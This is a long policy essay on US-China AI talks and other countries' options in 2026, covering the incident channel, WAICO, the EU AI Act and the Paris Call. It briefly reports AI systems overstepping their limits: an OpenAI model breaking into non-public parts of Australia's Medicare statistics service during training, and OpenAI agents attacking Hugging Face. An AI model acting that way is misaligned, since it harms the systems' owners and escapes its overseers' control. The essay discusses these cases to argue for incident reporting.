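In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons was easy to make, because neither military was known to want a computer to launch its missiles. It covers only the final decision. Using AI to sort radar data in an early-warning system would not break it, even if a false alarm persuaded a president to launch. Still, it is the only specific limit on military AI that both governments have put in writing.

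### Trade officials take over

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalize it. China announced new talks a few days later, and by July the governments had released few details. Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators distrusted the idea, thinking Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. When officials met in Chengdu in July, they disagreed about distillation.

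Diplomats dominated the Biden-Xi summits, according to *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Under Trump, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, took a leading part, and technology executives came to the state dinners. SIPRI thinks this change helped the summits deal with more concrete arrangements.

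Bessent and He met on September 20 at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Afterwards, Bessent announced that the two countries had established an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for them to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese side disclosed much less. The Xinhua report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry calling the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

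Putting AI in the trade talks has an advantage, since Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' attention, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks. Brookings would prefer frequent meetings between technical experts from government agencies, with any discussion of export controls kept separate.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, the same week that AI executives addressed the Security Council in New York. The White House published its results from the visit late on Friday night, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council and foreign ministry published theirs on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the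 United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the complete Chinese list.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of a China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
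| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

Apart from the name, the passages are nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. The difference in dates is small, because "by November" would only have allowed an earlier meeting.

The name for the technology could cause more trouble. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." China's text uses "AI" throughout. In November, Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting used the Chinese for "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's words and the ordinary term for AI when reporting Xi's. Beijing seems to regard "super intelligence" as Trump's term rather than a shared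 one.

Readers who take "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense might conclude from the American text that the channel covers no existing system, while those who take the Chinese text literally might think it covers a faulty chatbot. The two governments could solve this by writing down which systems they mean, whatever they call them.

Washington and Beijing also seem to want different outcomes from the dialogue. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that he went further a month later, calling for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards." That comes close to the global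 governance that Kratsios had already rejected. The talks can probably continue despite this disagreement as long as they stick to incidents and testing.

According to the Chinese list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible," which could matter for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found the Chinese statement light on details. It is unclear whether a warning about a military AI system malfunctioning near Taiwan would go through the military line or the new incident channel.

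### The military pledge in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, for the third time that year. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," as AsiaOne reported. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

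The two versions differ a good deal. Some warships have guns that, once the crew has switched them on, fire at incoming missiles automatically because a person would react too slowly. A rule requiring human involvement in "any" military decision might forbid this, unless switching on the gun counts as involvement. A rule about major operations would not affect these guns.

Human involvement is also a weaker standard than human control. A general who approves an attack by a thousand drones is involved in it, even if the drones then choose their own targets. The Lima statement covered far less, but it required human control over one clearly defined decision.

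In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi said that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides also agreed to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The pledge could reappear in that plan. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety but didn't explain what these were.

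The military pledge therefore rests on Bessent's word. He may well be right, since governments often leave things out of their accounts of meetings, and Xi's remark about human control is consistent with what Bessent described. But Washington can hardly hold Beijing to a promise it has not publicly acknowledged. Even a written promise would be hard to verify, because a drone that picked its own target looks much like one that a person aimed.

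### Did the November exchange happen?

On November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not announced a date for a separate session. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary had not listed Bessent's topics.

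By early December there seemed to be no public account of a separate session. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. That conversation would be a poor substitute for the technical follow-up SIPRI had expected.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected them to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce, and neither government has announced plans for AI at the meeting. The United States, which is hosting the summit, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI would probably come in the two presidents' own meeting.

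### What nobody has settled

An incident channel needs agreed procedures, and the two governments have published almost none.

| Question | What officials have said | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which incidents count? | In September, those that could threaten national security; in November, "serious" ones | A definition or a list of examples |
| Who staffs the line? | Nothing | A named office in each country, with people who understand the models |
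| How fast must each side act? | Warnings should be swift | Deadlines for the warning and for a reply |
| What follows an alert? | Nothing | Whether the sender owes more information, and what the receiver may do with it |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) identified some of these gaps within hours of the announcement, and they were still open in mid-November. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, wants designated contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures, so that each side can quickly find out what has happened and whether the other side intended it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun and the Singapore researcher Manoj Harjani, who notes that the plan has no role for private companies. This omission is serious because a company will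 usually know about its own runaway model before any government does.

### Would it have covered the Medicare breach?

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government did not hear about the incident until September.

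If the incident channel had already existed and the model had instead entered a statistics service run by China's health insurance agency, Washington might have stayed silent under the American proposal of September, deciding that a leak of health statistics did not threaten China's national security. It would have had more reason to report the case under the wording Bessent used in November, because an AI system breaking into a foreign government's computers without instructions is serious even if it takes nothing valuable.

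But Washington could report only what it knew. The published texts put no duty on companies, so OpenAI could have taken as long to tell its own government as it took to tell Australia's. In the meantime, Chinese security staff might have found the intrusion in their logs and traced it to American servers. They would probably have suspected American espionage before they considered an unsupervised training exercise.

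Even without a warning, the channel could have helped at this point if Beijing had used it to ask what was happening. Washington would then have had to check with OpenAI and answer quickly. Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that it was an accident, since a spy agency would say the same thing. Server logs showing the model's actions would make the explanation more credible, but OpenAI might object that they reveal how it trains its models.

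So the channel, as the governments have described it, might well have missed the case. A more useful rule would cover any unauthorized entry by a developer's own AI into the other country's government systems or critical infrastructure, whatever the damage. The developer would have to tell its government within about a day of finding out, and that government would have to warn the other country within another day. The first message could give only the system affected, the dates, and whether the model had stopped.

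Even this rule would work badly for open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country used a copy of Kimi K3 to attack an American hospital, Moonshot and Beijing might not know. American investigators might identify the model before Beijing had heard of the attack.

### What earlier hotlines can teach

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create their hotline in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, American officials had taken nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The hotline carried typed text, and each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

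During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that American aircraft heading across the Mediterranean were going to investigate an attack on an American ship. The Soviets could see the planes and might have misread their purpose. An AI channel between Washington and Beijing could help in the same way when one side detects an intrusion that the other knows was an accident.

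The hotline agreement did not specify which events to report, but a separate 1971 agreement required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Washington and Beijing have in effect agreed on the AI equivalent of the hotline, but not on a rule requiring them to notify each other of specific kinds of AI incidents.

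The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 because their warships had been colliding and harassing one another. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks, and to signal their intentions. Their officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. A similar agreement for AI might forbid developers to test hacking agents on machines connected to the open internet, and have technical staff from both countries review the year's accidents together.

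In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose learning from a similar US-China arrangement, the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. That seems right for ordinary years, but in 2022 China canceled the maritime meetings to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

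Telephone lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, reports that calls went unanswered after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan Island in 2001. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk.

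That military line also requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call. At its typical pace in AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra could have taken over the simulated company network three times in that time.

A 2015 deal is an even closer precedent. During a state visit by Xi, the two countries promised not to support the hacking of companies for commercial gain, and agreed to set up a hotline for problems with cybercrime cases. ChinaTalk calls the results short-lived. Despite the hotline, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise by 2018.

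Beijing has sometimes shown displeasure by refusing to talk, so an AI channel may work best if its use is routine. The technical offices that already handle cyberattacks could exchange test messages every week and minor reports every month. A Chinese engineer might then answer a warning about a runaway model without first checking whether the Politburo would object because of a dispute over Taiwan. This might stop some incidents from becoming crises, but in a real crisis the answer would have to come from someone with authority over the armed forces.

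### Insight, symbolism or help for a rival?

Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, thinks the talks are worth having just for what Washington can learn about where China is going with AI and what its successes and failures are (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She added that by refusing to talk, the United States would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it."

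This is a reasonable argument to make to a skeptical Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too. If they think American delegates have come to look for weaknesses, they will send uninformed delegates who say little. Insight is a better reason for talks when both sides gain it, for instance by learning that the other's engineers worry about the same failure.

Other supporters care more about making talks routine. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the September plans for working-level contacts and crisis management could help the relationship stay stable for longer. Sun similarly argues that the channel can work without mutual trust,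 as long as both countries accept that they are vulnerable. The Brookings-Tsinghua meetings lend this some support because they have continued through seven years of poor relations, but the scholars who attend them have less to lose by talking than governments do.

Skeptics say the talks may be mostly symbolic. Harjani expects "little will change" in the competition. Tsinghua's center for international security, CISS, warned over the summer that China had not publicly set out an agenda, and that rivalry might overshadow the dialogue unless both governments brought their policies closer to their stated aims. The Center for American Progress had wanted the September session to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development. The published results mention neither, and Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American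 leadership.

So far the skeptics have the stronger case. The two governments have met about AI on and off since 2024 and have not yet published a definition of an incident. But it would not take much to prove the skeptics wrong. If each side named an office, sent a test message and reported one embarrassing accident, the channel would have achieved more than the Geneva talks did.

The risk of helping a rival depends on what the two sides share. Beijing could learn little about building a better model from a warning that an American agent has entered a Chinese network. Testing methods are more sensitive, because questions that reveal whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a bank also show a developer which skills to train. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that isn't sensitive, such as how each side decides that a model needs extra safeguards.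 Keeping all its methods secret would also carry a risk for the United States, since a badly tested Chinese model could end up on American computers within days of its release.

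## What can other countries do?

More than 190 countries are not part of the talks between the United States and China, though the results will affect them. They can join a coalition led by either power, make their own rules, work together in smaller groups, or use systems that neither power can switch off. Many are trying several of these options at once.

### How China built WAICO

In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which proposed that all countries, whatever their size, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) traces this idea through Shanghai's annual July conferences. The 2024 conference issued a declaration of general aims. In 2025 China published a 13-point action plan and called for a new organization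 to promote cooperation on AI.

According to Basu (2026) in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Beijing used to concentrate on building other countries' digital infrastructure and setting the accompanying technical standards, but now also wants to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance. The timing helped because, as Basu writes in a passage quoted by India's World, Washington was rapidly retreating from international work on cyber and AI norms.

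Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, and the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence lent WAICO some of the UN's standing, although it is separate from the UN.

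### Who joined and who stayed out

Besides China, the original signatories were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries (including South Africa and Kenya) and twelve Asian countries (including Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan) (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed two weeks later (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). By November, China counted 38 founding members.

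No Western country has joined WAICO, and India's World expects none to. India isn't among the reported signatories either. China is the only member that builds frontier models, so WAICO cannot make rules for most of the companies that other countries worry about. It could still influence which models its members buy and what standards they expect.

Members can keep their ties with the United States. Kenya helped launch the network of AI safety institutes with the United States in 2024. At the Shanghai conference, Kazakhstan's president praised China's leadership, eight months after his country reached a deal worth up to $2 billion for Nvidia chips.

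### What the agreement contains

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the founding agreement article by article. It gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all;
- to expand cooperation and create fair conditions for developing AI;
- to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't;
- to deal with AI's risks together.

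WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source development. Magliveras does not describe any power to inspect laboratories or limit what members may build. In July Xinhua reported that joining would place no "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development.

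A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat supports it. A quorum is two thirds of the members. The Council tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can pass a decision.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and everyone votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

The first row matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then carry a decision if two members attended and one abstained. The low threshold lets WAICO start early, but it could have very few members in its first months.

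China has no veto in WAICO and, with all 38 members voting, would need twelve others to block a decision. Its influence comes mainly from hosting the organization and supplying most of the technology, though money may add to it. Members pay according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, possibly adjusted for their level of development. WAICO can also accept money from outside donors, including companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's aims. A Chinese cloud company could presumably pay for a training program that uses its own products.

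Any state can apply to join WAICO, and a member can leave with a year's notice. These easy terms suit an organization that requires little of its members. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding rules that the UN would find hard to ignore, but members would then have to accept the kind of constraint that China has told them not to expect.

### What WAICO has done since July

WAICO has done very little so far. China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was the first country to ratify it and would now push to get the organization running, Xinhua reported. Two more ratifications were still needed, and neither seems to have been publicly reported by early December.

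The concrete offers so far come from China. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists what Xi promised over five years:

- 5,000 training places for people from developing countries;
- AI application centers with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc;
- an AI weather-warning system called Mazu in 30 countries.

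A thousand training places a year, shared among roughly 130 developing countries, is only seven or eight people per country. But even a few trained people could make a difference in a ministry where nobody can judge an AI contract. Storm warnings are also useful, whatever the motive for providing them.

The bigger attraction is that Chinese models are cheap and open. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats this as the basis of Beijing's attempt to set rules with developing countries. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes Chinese officials and executives at a UN conference telling ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere how open-source AI could help their economies.

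Cronin warns in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* that countries accepting this help could become more dependent on China than they did by borrowing from it. The danger depends on the product. A government can keep running a downloaded model even if it quarrels with Beijing, and can replace it with another. A Chinese-built data center would be much harder to replace if its chips, software and maintenance all came from one supplier.

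### What Washington offers

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, invites groups of US companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centers, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support the chosen packages with loans and diplomacy. Buyers get better technology than China can sell them, but the US government has shown that it will cut foreigners off. The program also treats other countries as customers, without the vote that WAICO gives its members.

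Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is closer to a coalition. Its members sign a nonbinding declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The group chose members for what they contribute, such as Japanese chipmaking equipment or Gulf money and energy, and most poor countries have little to offer. Like WAICO, it sets no limits on frontier models.

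Joining Pax Silica has not guaranteed good treatment from Washington. Singapore signed, but when Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, it put Singapore on the list of five countries that now need a license for advanced chips. Three of the others, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, belong to WAICO. Washington's worries about diverted chips evidently outweighed Singapore's signature. Washington did relax its chip curbs on the Emirates after they supported it in the Iran conflict, according to a headline listed with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Military support helped more than signing a declaration, but few countries can offer it.

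Countries that both the US and China want as AI partners can bargain with them. According to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026), both powers are increasingly looking for such partners in Southeast Asia. A government there might take Chinese training and American chips, as long as neither side demands that it choose.

### Can Europe change what American companies do?

The European Union has the strongest law on frontier models outside the United States and China. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The example model in the first section was trained with twelve times that amount. The developer of such a model must test it for severe risks, reduce them, protect the model's weights and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever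 the company is based.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents and access to a model, and RUSI notes that the office may appoint independent experts to test the model. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. Four months is too short to judge how well the Commission will use these powers.

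European rules can affect people elsewhere because companies usually sell the same model everywhere. A developer that tests its model and fixes a fault for European customers has little reason to leave the fault in for others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply with the law. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. But RUSI points out that the code asks companies to give outside testers "appropriate access" without defining it, and that companies are wary of opening their models to an office that can punish them.

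Two earlier Italian cases show that a regulator can restrict a chatbot service but can't stop people from downloading a model whose weights are public. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there. OpenAI added privacy notices and an age check and restored the service within about a month. In January 2025 the same authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the weights.

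Companies can also exclude Europe from their releases. Meta released some of its Llama models, which handle images as well as text, under licenses that gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Washington can retaliate too, and governments that depend on American chips have to take that seriously. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

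The EU can therefore probably raise the minimum standard for products that companies want to sell in Europe. It has much less influence over models that companies use only internally, or over downloaded weights from a developer with no European business to lose.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that a safety group thought the call was too weak. That criticism seems fair, because the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

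The most useful part of the Paris Call is the companies' promise to share warnings, because the incident channel between Washington and Beijing has no role for companies. But the promise has no deadline, so OpenAI could take as long to report an incident as it took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach and still say it had kept its word. The signatories could agree among themselves on a limit of, say, three days.

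Macron tried this approach in 2018, when he launched the Paris Call on cybersecurity without the United States, China or Russia. Dozens of countries and hundreds of companies eventually backed it, and the United States joined in 2021. This suggests that a small group can grow and even win over a reluctant power after a change of president, but the Paris Call didn't stop governments from hacking each other.

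### A pact among middle powers

At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that middle powers must act together or be at the mercy of great powers. On AI, he wanted to avoid having to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the largest cloud companies. An earlier section described one proposal for such cooperation, a joint laboratory for "bridge powers".

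Others want middle powers to agree on rules instead. Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence want these countries to adopt the ban first and then press the United States and China to join, starting with trade restrictions. This plan has the same weakness as a certification system without the United States, because members would have to give up the best models. Countries that aren't building superintelligence could easily accept a ban, but a ban that covered only them would do little to prevent its development.

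A less ambitious pact looks more achievable. Members could accept one another's safety tests, so that companies face one set of requirements instead of a dozen. They could also buy access to models together and require suppliers to warn them before withdrawing a model. No contract could override an American export order. But Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with one in June, and a group of large customers would be better placed than a single hospital to ask Washington for a longer transition next time.

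### Systems that nobody can switch off

RUSI argues that the June cut-off of foreign users strengthened the push for "AI sovereignty", which usually means having AI that a foreign government can't take away. It mentions a European package to support home-grown AI tools and the computing infrastructure behind them, and a plan by BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others to build Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Both appeared around the time of the directive, too soon to have been planned in response, but it gave their supporters a much better argument.

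The leaders of America's closest allies could have objected to the directive that month, when they met Amodei at the G7 summit in Evian, France. RUSI reports that it did not come up and that the meeting settled nothing. If these leaders could not raise the ban while it was in force, a smaller country could hardly expect to negotiate an exemption from the next one.

Countries can reduce their dependence on foreign AI to different degrees. Training a frontier model from scratch gives the most control, but few countries can afford it. Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper, and Singapore's national program does this with Alibaba's Qwen. Chile's then president, Gabriel Boric, announced Latam-GPT in February 2026. The model is meant to reflect Latin American languages and culture better than foreign models do. It reportedly cost about $550,000, and its developers trained the first version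 on Amazon's cloud.

Singapore could keep using the Qwen weights it already has even if Washington or Beijing changed its policy. But it would still depend on Alibaba for the next version, and China's draft export controls would let Beijing stop granting automatic licenses for open releases. Singapore would also need chips, and the United States still controls the best ones.

For most countries, the sensible goal is to be able to switch between AI models. A health ministry that has tested two or three models, keeps its own records and can run at least one model on local machines would be able to keep working through a ban on access, with some inconvenience. These preparations cost much less than building a national frontier model and probably protect patients better.

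### What leverage do they have?

| Source of leverage | Who has it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large markets | The EU, India | Companies can withhold products, and Washington can retaliate |
| Chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands, Japan | It often contains American parts, and machines already sold keep working |
| Chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Both rely on the United States for defense |
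| Cheap energy and land | Gulf states, among others | Developers can build elsewhere, and the sites need American chips |
| Data | Countries with good health records or rare languages | Developers have already collected most public text |
| UN votes | Developing countries | The General Assembly cannot bind anyone on AI |

The supply chain looks like other countries' strongest source of leverage. Neither the US nor China can build the most advanced chips in quantity without Dutch machines, and American companies depend heavily on Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. In theory, these suppliers could demand safety rules in return for continued sales.

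So far they have used this power mostly on Washington's behalf. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan limited sales of chipmaking machines to China after American pressure. Using it against the United States would be far riskier, because ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in San Diego, and American troops help defend Japan and South Korea. Carrying out such a threat would hurt the country making it more than the United States, so the threat isn't very convincing.

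UN votes are weaker than market power but easier to use. The General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel over American opposition, so a large majority can create institutions that a great power dislikes, but it can't make companies answer the panel's questions. Combining votes with market power would work better. For example, if the EU required developers to report incidents in a format designed by the UN panel, countries with no market power would benefit from the EU's.

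### The case against denying technology

At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology." Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reads this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favor a few top models over open-source ones.

There are good reasons for the complaint. Developing countries did not create the most dangerous models, and they stand to gain a great deal from AI doctors and teachers where human ones are scarce. They also need strong models for defense. Roytburg reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, its staff tried to use closed American models to fight back, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. A power company in Lahore can expect more trouble of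 this kind than a well-known company with offices in New York and Paris.

Pakistan has also faced rules like these before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to coordinate their export controls. The group was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but many developing countries complained that it also kept civilian technology from them. In 2008 it made an exception for India, with American support, but it has never made one for Pakistan. A Pakistani diplomat could reasonably conclude that such groups relax their rules for countries they find useful.

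The reply is that uncontrolled spread would hurt the same countries, perhaps most of all. In April 2022 a criminal gang's ransomware crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry, and the new president declared a national emergency the next month. At the end of May, a separate ransomware attack disrupted the public health system. People carried out both attacks with ordinary tools. A model that can take over a company network for $168 would let far more criminals attack countries with old software and few security staff. An engineered disease would also kill more people where hospitals are already full.

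Both arguments are partly right. Poor countries have an interest in delaying the release of the most dangerous abilities, but only if they can use the delay. Under the American scheme of June 2026, the developer and the US government choose which trusted partners get a new model early. If hospitals and power companies in developing countries are never chosen, the delay protects others but not them. An agreement that reserved early access and some expert help for defenders in those countries would answer much of Pakistan's objection. But the US government and the developers would have to trust those defenders with powerful tools, some of which would probably leak.

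### Do rival blocs help or hinder common rules?

China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes two diverging paths in global AI governance, one led by China and centered on open-source development through WAICO, the other led by the United States and centered on export controls. This simplifies the two governments' policies, but many officials think in these terms, which can make agreement harder.

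Blocs could do harm by adopting different tests and definitions, so that Brussels would not accept a safety certification from Shanghai. A country might vote against a sensible rule because the other bloc proposed it. Developers could choose the bloc with looser rules, and each bloc would have a reason to keep its rules loose, because strict ones might drive members to the other.

Rival groups of countries also have advantages. Competition gets poorer countries better offers, as Southeast Asian governments are finding. Small groups can agree faster than 193 countries can. WAICO includes governments that would never sign a text written in Washington or Brussels, so if it adopted a rule on reporting incidents, the rule might be accepted in countries where the Paris Call never will be.

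The Cold War offers some support for this. The United States and the Soviet Union led hostile alliances, yet both were founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and pressed their allies to follow its rules. Having two blocs made this simpler, because an agreement between the two superpowers covered most suppliers. But it worked because neither superpower wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China each want more countries to use their AI, and they have not yet agreed on which capabilities nobody should spread.

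For now, the blocs do less harm than talk of rival paths implies, mainly because they require so little of their members. WAICO and Pax Silica deal with the supply and use of AI, and a country can belong to either one and still sign a common rule on bioweapons or escaped agents. That would change if members had to follow their bloc's technical standards, or if Washington or Beijing began to supply chips and models only to countries that stay out of the other's organization. Countries that belong to groups on both sides, like Kenya, have the most to lose from such a demand, so they have good reason to get common definitions and tests written before anyone makes it.
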